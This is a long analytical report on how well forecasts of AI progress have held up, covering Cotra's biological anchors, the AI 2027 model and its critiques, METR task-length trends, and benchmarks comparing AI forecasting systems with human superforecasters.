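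AI advanced faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of those problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years. He had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%, partly because he expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Armstrong and colleagues used the same distinction, between "grind" and "insight", to judge AI predictions, but here it misled forecasters.

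Todd selected the forecasts to compare and graded some of his own, so his comparison is less rigorous than the institute's scoring. But most of the misses are too large for generous grading to matter, and he also includes predictions that went well. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected little visible effect on economic growth or employment by now.

### Did the outside view mislead?

In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters who used comparison classes were more accurate, and superforecasters also used them for AI. One superforecaster in the persuasion tournament recalled that many others saw recent AI progress as the same hype that had ended in disappointment before. This was a reasonable base rate, since Simon's ten-year predictions and many later ones had failed, but those predictions were about human-level intelligence. Their failure rate is weak evidence of how fast scores rise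 on a particular test, and recent gains on that test or similar ones were a better comparison.

Extending the recent trend would have corrected much of the error. It would have helped on Cybench, and nobody beat it across the tournament's 38 questions. It still gave forecasts that were too low where growth accelerated, as with revenue. Forecasters also had to decide which trend to extend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd could not tell in early 2025 whether this would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the slow trend and the fast one. The fast trend continued. Todd also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as the next step after a rise from 2% to 4%, although scores that are doubling would go from 10% to 20%. He reports that his forecasts improved after he fixed both errors.

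Domain knowledge helped when it was specific and recent. At the start of the persuasion tournament, superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, barely above Minerva's recent score, because they had not taken that result into account. The AI experts gave much higher numbers, and Steinhardt suspects that some of them had seen the Minerva result in time. One person who took part in both the Hypermind forecasts and the tournament stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result months before its release. Company leaders also see unpublished results, which may be why their forecasts came closest, although they have a commercial motive to promise fast progress.

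None of these exercises shows that longer arguments corrected the error. The tournament's participants wrote and debated for months but barely changed their forecasts. Superforecasters did raise their MATH forecasts between the first and last rounds, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's published results as a warning "to not underestimate future progress". That warning rested on a simple comparison between the forecast of 12.7% and the actual result of 50.3%.

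## Long models of AI progress since 2020: biological anchors and AI 2027

People who answered AI surveys after 2021 seldom wrote more than a paragraph per question, but two other forecasts came with far longer justifications. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report of more than 200 pages on when companies could afford to train an AI powerful enough to transform the economy. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake people, backed by five research appendices and a computer simulation. The main dates in both forecasts are still ahead, but researchers can already compare many of their inputs and intermediate claims with what happened.

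### From computation to a date

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* treats the arrival of transformative AI as a question about computation. AI systems learn by performing huge numbers of arithmetic steps on their training data, and systems trained with more steps have generally been more capable. Cotra estimated four quantities:

1. the number of steps needed to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020
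2. the number of steps a dollar buys, which rises each year
3. the amount a company would spend on one training run
4. the rate at which better algorithms reduce the steps needed for the same result

Moravec had compared computers with the brain to estimate the computing power needed to run a mind. Cotra also estimated the computation needed to train one. Nobody knew that number, so she took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. Some start from the computing power of the human brain and make different assumptions about how far ahead the AI must learn to plan. Another counts the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she set aside 10% of her probability in case all the anchors were far too low.

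*Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the biological anchors model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

A simplified version shows how the parts combine. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ steps. Suppose a transformative system needs 10³⁵, which is a trillion times as many. Price and spending together increase the steps a company can afford about 2.8-fold a year, and better algorithms make each step worth 1.3 times as much, so "effective" computation grows 3.6-fold a year. The time needed is

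12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years,

which gives a date of about 2042. Cotra's own median is later, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once training runs became very expensive.

### The input that was wrong

Alexander revisited the forecast in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which compares Cotra's inputs with measurements from 2020 to 2025 that John Crox took from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She left out the growing length of training runs. Her large error was to assume that algorithms would improve 1.3-fold a year, when they improved about threefold.

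The table reruns the simplified example with different inputs.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective computation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's: algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| Algorithms improve 1.7-fold, the rate in her main source | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold, as measured later | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
| Algorithms and affordable computation both as measured later | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

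Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. Cotra relied mainly on a single paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system nobody has built. This adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

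Cotra had warned that, of the model's four main parts, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". The anchors attracted most of the criticism but mattered much less than the algorithmic estimate. In the simplified example, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by about five years, while the error on algorithms moves it by almost nine. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, the human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued early on that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses.

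The model's range of likely dates was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast made in early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had entered some of the most important inputs as single values. If she had entered a range for algorithmic progress, the model would have given more weight to early dates.

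In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox found that Davidson's version gives 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander counts this in the method's favour because it matches what many people now expect, but current opinion could be wrong. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge of which approach to AI forecasting works.

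Cotra has changed her estimate several times. By 2022 her median was 2040. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of the year, and a month later she wrote that for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled this out. In November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

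### Has "the trick" ever worked?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) opens with an imaginary argument with Moravec in 1988, when Moravec had just used the brain's computing power to project human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky saw Cotra's report as the latest in a series of such estimates. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation in different ways, so the amount a brain needs is a poor guide to the amount an AI system needs. He thought people could predict that AI would arrive eventually, but that they almost never get the timing of a new technology right until it is about two years away, and often not even then.

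This is an outside-view argument with a small comparison class. Moravec's 1988 date failed, but his later forecast for the 2020s looks much better. Yudkowsky also had an inside-view argument. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did because he thought someone would invent a new method that made her calculation irrelevant. In Alexander's judgment, this had not happened by early 2026, and progress had come mostly from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed. Yudkowsky's dates have held up better than Cotra's so far, but not for the reason he thought most likely.

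Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation had commissioned the report, replied that Yudkowsky misread its purpose. Karnofsky used it to set bounds on when AI might arrive, not to pinpoint a year. If a brute-force version of today's methods would be affordable by the middle of the century, a cleverer method could only make AI arrive sooner. On this reading, 2052 is an upper bound on the date, and nothing since has contradicted it. But Cotra also published a 10% chance of AI arriving by 2031, and that estimate gave too little probability to fast progress.

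The stronger defence of an explicit model is that people can correct it one part at a time. Crox could replace the algorithm figure, keep the rest, and see how far the date moved. Nobody could do this with Yudkowsky's expectation of a new method. However, the correction came five years later. In 2020 a reader could see that the algorithm figure was weakly supported, but not whether it was too high or too low.

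### The length of tasks that AI can complete

*AI 2027* starts from a different measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

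In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A steady exponential fitted the data better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A forecast based on this trend can be stated in one sentence with one growth rate. METR also noted that the doubling time since 2024 looked closer to three to five months, but according to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), only six data points supported that.

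### How the AI 2027 timeline model works

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which a fictional company's AI automates coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI employee. The authors called 2027 their single most likely year, but their median dates were later. A story with so many steps has a low chance of coming true in every detail. Co-author Eli Lifland accepts this in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but says that working through specific hypotheses is still valuable.

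A separate appendix supplies the dates. It forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of an AI company's best engineers far faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods has four steps:

1. Start from the longest tasks that AI completed 80% of the time in early 2025, which took people 15 minutes.
2. Assume that this length doubles every 4.5 months at first.
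3. Choose the length that would amount to a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
4. Shorten the wait to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach the two thresholds in working time, and it leaves out step 4.

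| Threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This delays the forecast by more than two years on the constant curve, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve. On the latter, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the time horizon reaches infinity after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The superexponential curve therefore implies a superhuman coder by about the start of 2029, whatever the threshold.

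### titotal's critique

In June 2025, titotal, a blogger with a background in computational physics, examined the code in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) and objected mainly to that curve. The model uses the 10% figure without a stated reason or a range of uncertainty, although the result depends heavily on it. When a Reddit user changed the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date was still 2026.

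titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past almost equally well, but one predicted infinitely long tasks by 2030 and the other predicted tasks of a few months. METR had only 11 data points, and the full model had nine or more adjustable parameters. As with the solar formula that Nagy and colleagues dropped, a close fit to the past says little when a model has that much freedom.

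Step 4 had another problem. titotal ran the speed-up equation backwards and found that it implied AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution over that period was 3% to 30%.

AI 2027 prefers its other method, "benchmarks and gaps", which first predicts when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench and then adds estimates of the time needed to close several remaining gaps. The appendix shows a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters entered themselves. Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" those dates. Jurkovic's most likely date for reaching the target score of 1.5 was in the second half of 2025, but the best score at the end of that year was 1.13.

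A graph that the authors circulated widely did not come from the model either, so people could check new AI systems against its curve and mistakenly believe they were testing the model. The graph also left out the two oldest AI systems, whose scores would have made the fit look worse, and put the latest one at 30 minutes instead of 15.

titotal made a mistake too, and corrected an accusation that the authors had left the RE-Bench dates out of their write-up. The more important limit is that the critique was about method. titotal argued that a forecaster should estimate the long-run rate of growth, since the recent speed-up might be a blip. The speed-up lasted, so that advice would have produced a worse forecast of the next year than the model did.

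### What the authors changed

Lifland checked the critique for errors before it was published, accepted several points, and agreed that the graph did not represent the model. He defended the model as the least bad one available, and said that publishing it showed readers where the dates came from and let others improve on it. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the appendix, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

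Lifland had not fully trusted the simulation either. It forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes he couldn't identify. The group replaced the model in December 2025, and the group's later forecasts use slightly different milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its software engineers to do so, and a "superhuman AI researcher" would replace all its researchers as well.

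| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the spring change. New measurements had shortened the doubling time that both men assumed. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that judgment alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

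In August the AI Futures Project added an extrapolation of how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI currently made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. Starting from a speed-up of 1.04, which he considered roughly a lower bound, puts it in spring 2030.

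The group also made a forecast from company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs to all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Less than three months later, an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI progress came in far above the model's forecast. METR spent weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even with its most aggressive settings, the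 model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All the authors then moved their forecasts to 2027. Outsiders cannot judge how well the evidence supports the move, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

### Grades for 2025 and 2026

The overall grade given earlier, 65% of the predicted pace and later 75%, averages over quite different results.

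| Claim in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue of $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Best Chinese models about 6 months behind by mid-2026 | About 7 months |
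| China merges its AI projects and gives priority to computing power by mid-2026 | No sign of it |

The authors also count several descriptions as right, including their prediction that AI assistants for everyday errands would struggle to find users while coding agents took off. They admit that some of their correct statements about how companies train AI were already true when they wrote them.

The overall grade depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate it. For 2025, they got 58% to 66% when they averaged by category, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% across individual predictions, seven of which concerned computing power. In August 2026 they raised the range to 70% to 90%, after dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Those scores had been among the clearest misses, so part of the improvement may come from the change in which predictions they counted.

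Readers also checked the claims. In the comments on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, one reader noted in August 2025 that SWE-Bench scores were about ten points below the AI 2027 scenario. Another noted that OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks 80% of the time, while the published graph showed four hours by the end of the year. In the forecasters' own grading, the length of tasks AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace on that graph but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the actual model. The graph, which is what most readers saw, was therefore much less accurate than the model.

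In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company has $55 billion in yearly revenue at the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, so the larger of them had at least $50 billion. In typical runs of the 2025 model that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, AI completes three-week tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The latest measurements are well short of that.

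### Which was closest on task length?

The 80% horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025 and, by Todd's figures, reached three hours in April 2026. The table shows what each rule would have predicted 13 months ahead, without step 4 of the *AI 2027* model.

| Rule | Forecast for April 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend (doubling every 7 months) | 0.9 hours |
| *AI 2027*, constant doubling time (4.5 months) | 1.9 hours |
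| *AI 2027*, accelerating curve | 2.4 hours |
| METR's 2024–25 trend (doubling every 3.5 months) | 3.3 hours |
| Measured | 3 hours |

The recent trend came closest, and the long-run trend was too low by a factor of three. Moving the starting date by a month or two would change the ranking of the closest rules, so the result doesn't show that the plain recent trend beats the accelerating curve. The *AI 2027* model did well mainly because it assumed a short doubling time, taken from the same data. Its more elaborate parts made little difference over one year.

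Cotra's expertise did not settle whether to follow the recent or the long-run trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, describes the forecast of the 50% horizon she made in January, when the best AI system managed five-hour tasks. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 in case the faster recent trend continued. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she revised her guess to more than 100. In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best systems now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly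 every 3.6 months. At that rate five hours becomes about 50 in a year, so her January forecast was too low, and her revision may turn out too high.

These lengths are imprecise. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was a much smaller advance than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. A steady doubling time can therefore hide changes in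 the real rate of progress.

The trend also covers only software tasks with checkable results, and METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do a professional's job. The trend doesn't measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, so the scenario's detail added something there. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the 1.7-fold acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If METR's estimate is right, the original scenario was closer on this point than the more careful model that replaced it.

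### Dates that have not arrived

No forecast of transformative AI has resolved. If it arrives in 2029, Cotra will have given that a chance of less than 10%, which would score poorly, though one unlikely outcome can happen by chance. If it arrives in 2050, her original median of 2052 will have been closer than her revised one of 2040. The 2027 forecasts will resolve much sooner. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher that year, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. Even then, it could be hard to settle whether a superhuman AI researcher exists, because that depends on whether a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, and no company is likely to face that choice.

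## AI systems as forecasters: does longer reasoning help?

A person who writes a long rationale with many sources has usually spent hours on the question, while an AI agent (a language model that searches and reads web pages by itself) needs about six minutes. In tests that Liptay and colleagues ran at FutureSearch, a typical agent read 5 to 20 pages in full, and its forecast cost between $0.14 and $0.55.

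People who habitually wrote more in the Good Judgment Project were somewhat more accurate, perhaps because they also spent more time on the questions. A long rationale from an AI system is not a sign of similar effort, but a model might still forecast better when it reasons for longer. Researchers can test this more directly than they can with people, by having the same model answer the same question with more or less reasoning.

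### How AI forecasters compare with skilled people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions that are still open when AI systems answer them. Half come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025, superforecasters still led the best model by 0.02 Brier points. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the field, reported that AI would catch up around November 2026 if progress continued at its past rate. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the startup Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

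The superforecasters' predictions in this comparison date from 2024. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that the AI systems are being compared with a snapshot. The institute adjusts for this statistically but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It has promised a new round with superforecasters.

Another weakness of the market questions is that entrants see the current market price, so a system could do well by repeating it, whatever rationale it attached. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 527 entrants on ForecastBench by August. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

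Metaculus avoids both problems by having ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions as AI bots, at about the same time and without either side seeing the other's forecasts. If an event happens, the score for that question is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability). Each side's probability is the median of a ten-member team. The table shows the average score per question.

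| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of −20 means that the Pros typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened, such as 61% when the bots gave 50%. The last two gaps are too small to tell from zero. The bots have also gained in the individual rankings. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in early 2026, but only four did in the summer. The leading bots are specialised systems, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

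### Asking a model to reason in a particular way

The easiest way to get more reasoning out of a model is to ask for it. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, 2025) reports a test of four models from 2024 on 100 yes-or-no questions. The basic prompt asked only for a percentage. Another 37 versions added an instruction or otherwise changed the wording, often drawing on what had helped human forecasters. The table shows how some of these versions changed the Brier score, and how far the forecasts were from 50% on average.

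| Added instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.4 points |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 | 13.9 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 | 16.7 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 | 17.5 |

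Only the last two changes were statistically significant, and both made the forecasts worse. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so even if the gain from using base rates is real, it is only about 5%. A second experiment combined several instructions and added OpenAI's early reasoning models, and again no prompt reliably helped.

The Bayesian prompt, which calls for the most rigorous-sounding argument in the table, also produced the boldest forecasts. Boldness can't fully explain its lower accuracy, because step-by-step reasoning also made the models bolder but didn't hurt accuracy. The result has some support from Metaculus, which found that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse in both of its prompt experiments, though the samples were small.

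Improvements from tuning a prompt also don't always carry over to live forecasting. Metaculus optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 until its forecasts came closer to those of the site's human crowd. But in the live tournament of autumn 2025, the tuned prompt averaged 2.76 points a question, lower than the original's 4.71.

### Models that think before they answer

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and many let the user set how much effort they spend. In early 2026 Metaculus entered eight pairs of bots that differed only in this setting. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the bot that reasoned more won in all eight pairs. If the setting made no difference, that would happen once in 256 times. The pairs answered the same questions, however, so they are not fully independent. With GPT-5.1, the high-effort bot averaged 11.3 points against its peers, and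 the standard one averaged 4.6. The gap was two to three points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Results from a year earlier were less consistent. Extra thinking helped OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but o3 did worse at high effort than at its normal setting.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) compares how well models that have learned to reason at length, and one that has not, predict which research ideas will succeed. GPT-5 became more accurate as its thinking budget grew, but by less each time, and the thinking version of Qwen3 beat the ordinary one by about five percentage points. Llama 3.1 only received an instruction to reason first, and its accuracy fell from 30.0% to 27.4%. On a test set from another research group, however, Llama scored 36.3% with reasoning and 12.8% without, so reasoning did not consistently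 hurt it.

A good procedure may partly substitute for long thinking. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that makes GPT-5.4 break a question into factors and search for evidence on each. The paper compares this system with GPT-5.4 thinking and searching freely on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. At low reasoning effort, the unstructured version became much less accurate, while the structured one stayed fairly stable. At medium and high effort, the structured version was more accurate and used substantially fewer searches. It also beat the market price at every setting, which no entrant on ForecastBench had reliably done by August. However, 90 questions that all resolved in one month are too few to be sure that the system can beat the market.

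The reader doesn't see much of this extra thinking. A model can think at length and then write two paragraphs, or think briefly and write ten pages, so the length of the finished rationale is a poor guide to which setting produced it.

### Simple bots against elaborate ones

Developers can also surround a model with software, called scaffolding, that searches repeatedly, has the model criticise itself and combines several forecasts. In the April to June 2025 tournament, Metaculus ran 42 house bots with almost no scaffolding. Each searched the internet once, used a prompt of about 30 lines, made five forecasts and submitted a combined answer. The house bot using o3 finished second of 96.

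The winning bot, by the developer Panshul42, was far more elaborate. It wrote one report on the outside view and another on the inside view, searched in six or seven steps, and combined five forecasts from several models. It scored 5,899 points against 5,131 for the o3 house bot, a gap that could be due to chance. Few other bots beat the house bot that ran on the same model as they did, and Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered most.

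The house prompt was short, but it covered much of what superforecasters do. It asked for the time left, the outcome if nothing changed, one way the event could fail to happen and one way it could happen, and it advised giving extra weight to the status quo.

By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered Metaculus's survey used a leading model, and scaffolding began to account for differences in their bots' performance. The top five elaborate bots beat a plain bot using the same model by 5 to 11 points a question. New models were adding about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of model progress. This estimate is probably somewhat high, because the five were the best performers in a large field and some of their lead was luck.

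The house bots also fell in the rankings. The best plain one came 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in early 2026, the first season with no Metaculus house bot in the top ten. Some of this may be because outside developers used newer models. Nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers in the survey used GPT-5.4, while the best house bot used GPT-5.1.

It is harder to say which parts of the scaffolding help. Among the autumn prize winners, developers who had their bots calculate base rates rigorously scored higher (r = .38), as did those who capped extreme forecasts (r = .48). Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* reports that both correlations were about zero in the next season's survey.

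| Feature of the bot, early 2026 | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Uses GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | .42 |
| Checks similar questions or markets | .34 |
| Reads web pages directly | .33 |
| Calls to a model per question | .20 |
| Calculates base rates | .02 |
| Criticises its own forecast | −.07 |
| Works through scenarios | −.10 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant after Metaculus corrects for testing 33 features. Before that correction, four had p-values below the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce one or two. The survey covers only about 40 bots, and a developer who ticked "base rates" may have implemented them badly. Still, the features that make a rationale look well reasoned had no visible effect, while the larger correlations mostly involve the model and the information it had. Metaculus advises developers to work on research before reasoning.

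### Separating research from judgment

Liptay and colleagues tested that distinction under controlled conditions. They used 1,417 questions from October 2025, all resolved by December, and saved about 10,000 web pages for each. An agent running on a model whose training data ended before October could search these pages as if it were still October. The researchers could therefore repeat any forecast without waiting for new events.

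First, four models did their own research as agents. Then the same models received identical research summaries and could not search further. Both times they had a short prompt with no forecasting advice.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, supplied research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

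Opus led when it chose what to read, but Gemini made better forecasts from the same evidence. Opus's lead as an agent therefore came from its research.

Extra information did not make GPT-5.4's forecasts more accurate overall. A Brier score equals a constant for the set of questions, plus calibration error, minus "refinement", which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The constant is the score for stating the overall base rate every time, about 0.199 here. With the supplied summaries, GPT-5.4's refinement improved from 0.057 to 0.068, so it was using more useful evidence. But its calibration error grew from 0.010 to 0.026, which more than offset the gain. All four models became less well calibrated with the summaries, and Liptay and colleagues don't know why.

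A longer prompt with forecasting tips improved Gemini's score with the supplied research from 0.141 to 0.129, but made no difference to Opus when it did its own research.

### What the more accurate rationales contained

FutureSearch also built a stronger agent, which scored 0.119 on 1,367 of the questions, compared with 0.130 for Opus (lower is better). It cost $1.68 a question, compared with $0.55 for Opus. A plain average of the four ordinary agents' forecasts scored 0.125, so averaging alone achieved about half of the improvement.

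Liptay and colleagues then had Gemini rank ten elements of good forecasting practice by how prominent they were in each rationale. The table shows how often each element ranked in the top three.

| Element | FutureSearch's agent | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 38% | 94% | 84% | 97% |
| Comparison classes | 39% | 34% | 37% | 24% |
| Mathematical or statistical models | 23% | 27% | 25% | 19% |
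| How the forecast could turn out wrong | 38% | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| Other perspectives | 20% | 5% | 2% | 2% |

The stronger agent's rationales spent far more space on how the forecast could fail and what it might have overlooked. This resembles the dialectical complexity of good human forecasters, but the comparison is weak evidence that such passages make forecasts more accurate. FutureSearch designed the structure of its agent's rationales, so some of the difference reflects the layout. Among the three ordinary agents, the one that discussed possible failure least was the second most accurate. Expert reviewers also thought the layout meant the stronger agent's figure for information-gathering couldn't be compared with the others. The ordinary agents can be compared with each other, and nearly all their rationales emphasised research, including those of GPT-5.4, the least accurate of the three,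 so a reader couldn't have picked the best agent by looking for signs of diligent research.

Such a rationale can cite a genuine, relevant quotation and still misread it. In one of its failures, Opus mistook a bargaining position for a commitment when forecasting whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a national strike of at least a week between mid-October and the end of 2025. It gave 72%, relying on the union president's statement that the next phase would be total. At the same press conference, the president had said that the union would meet later to decide on an indefinite strike. The stronger agent noted this kind of room to back down, along with progress on five of the union's seven demands, and gave 30%. No such strike took place, so Opus scored 0.52 and the stronger agent 0.09.

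Human experts reviewed 130 of the worst Opus forecasts and found serious reasoning errors in 24. In some, the agent had relied on a base rate after the process that produced it had been disrupted.

A single rationale also doesn't show how easily the model could have argued for a different forecast. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 38% of the questions, some runs gave probabilities above 50% and others below. Many of these were probably small differences around 50%, since the runs typically varied by about eight points. Repeating the model's forecast costs about 50 cents, whereas a human analyst can't forget a question and write the memo again.

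### Does the rationale show how the model reached its number?

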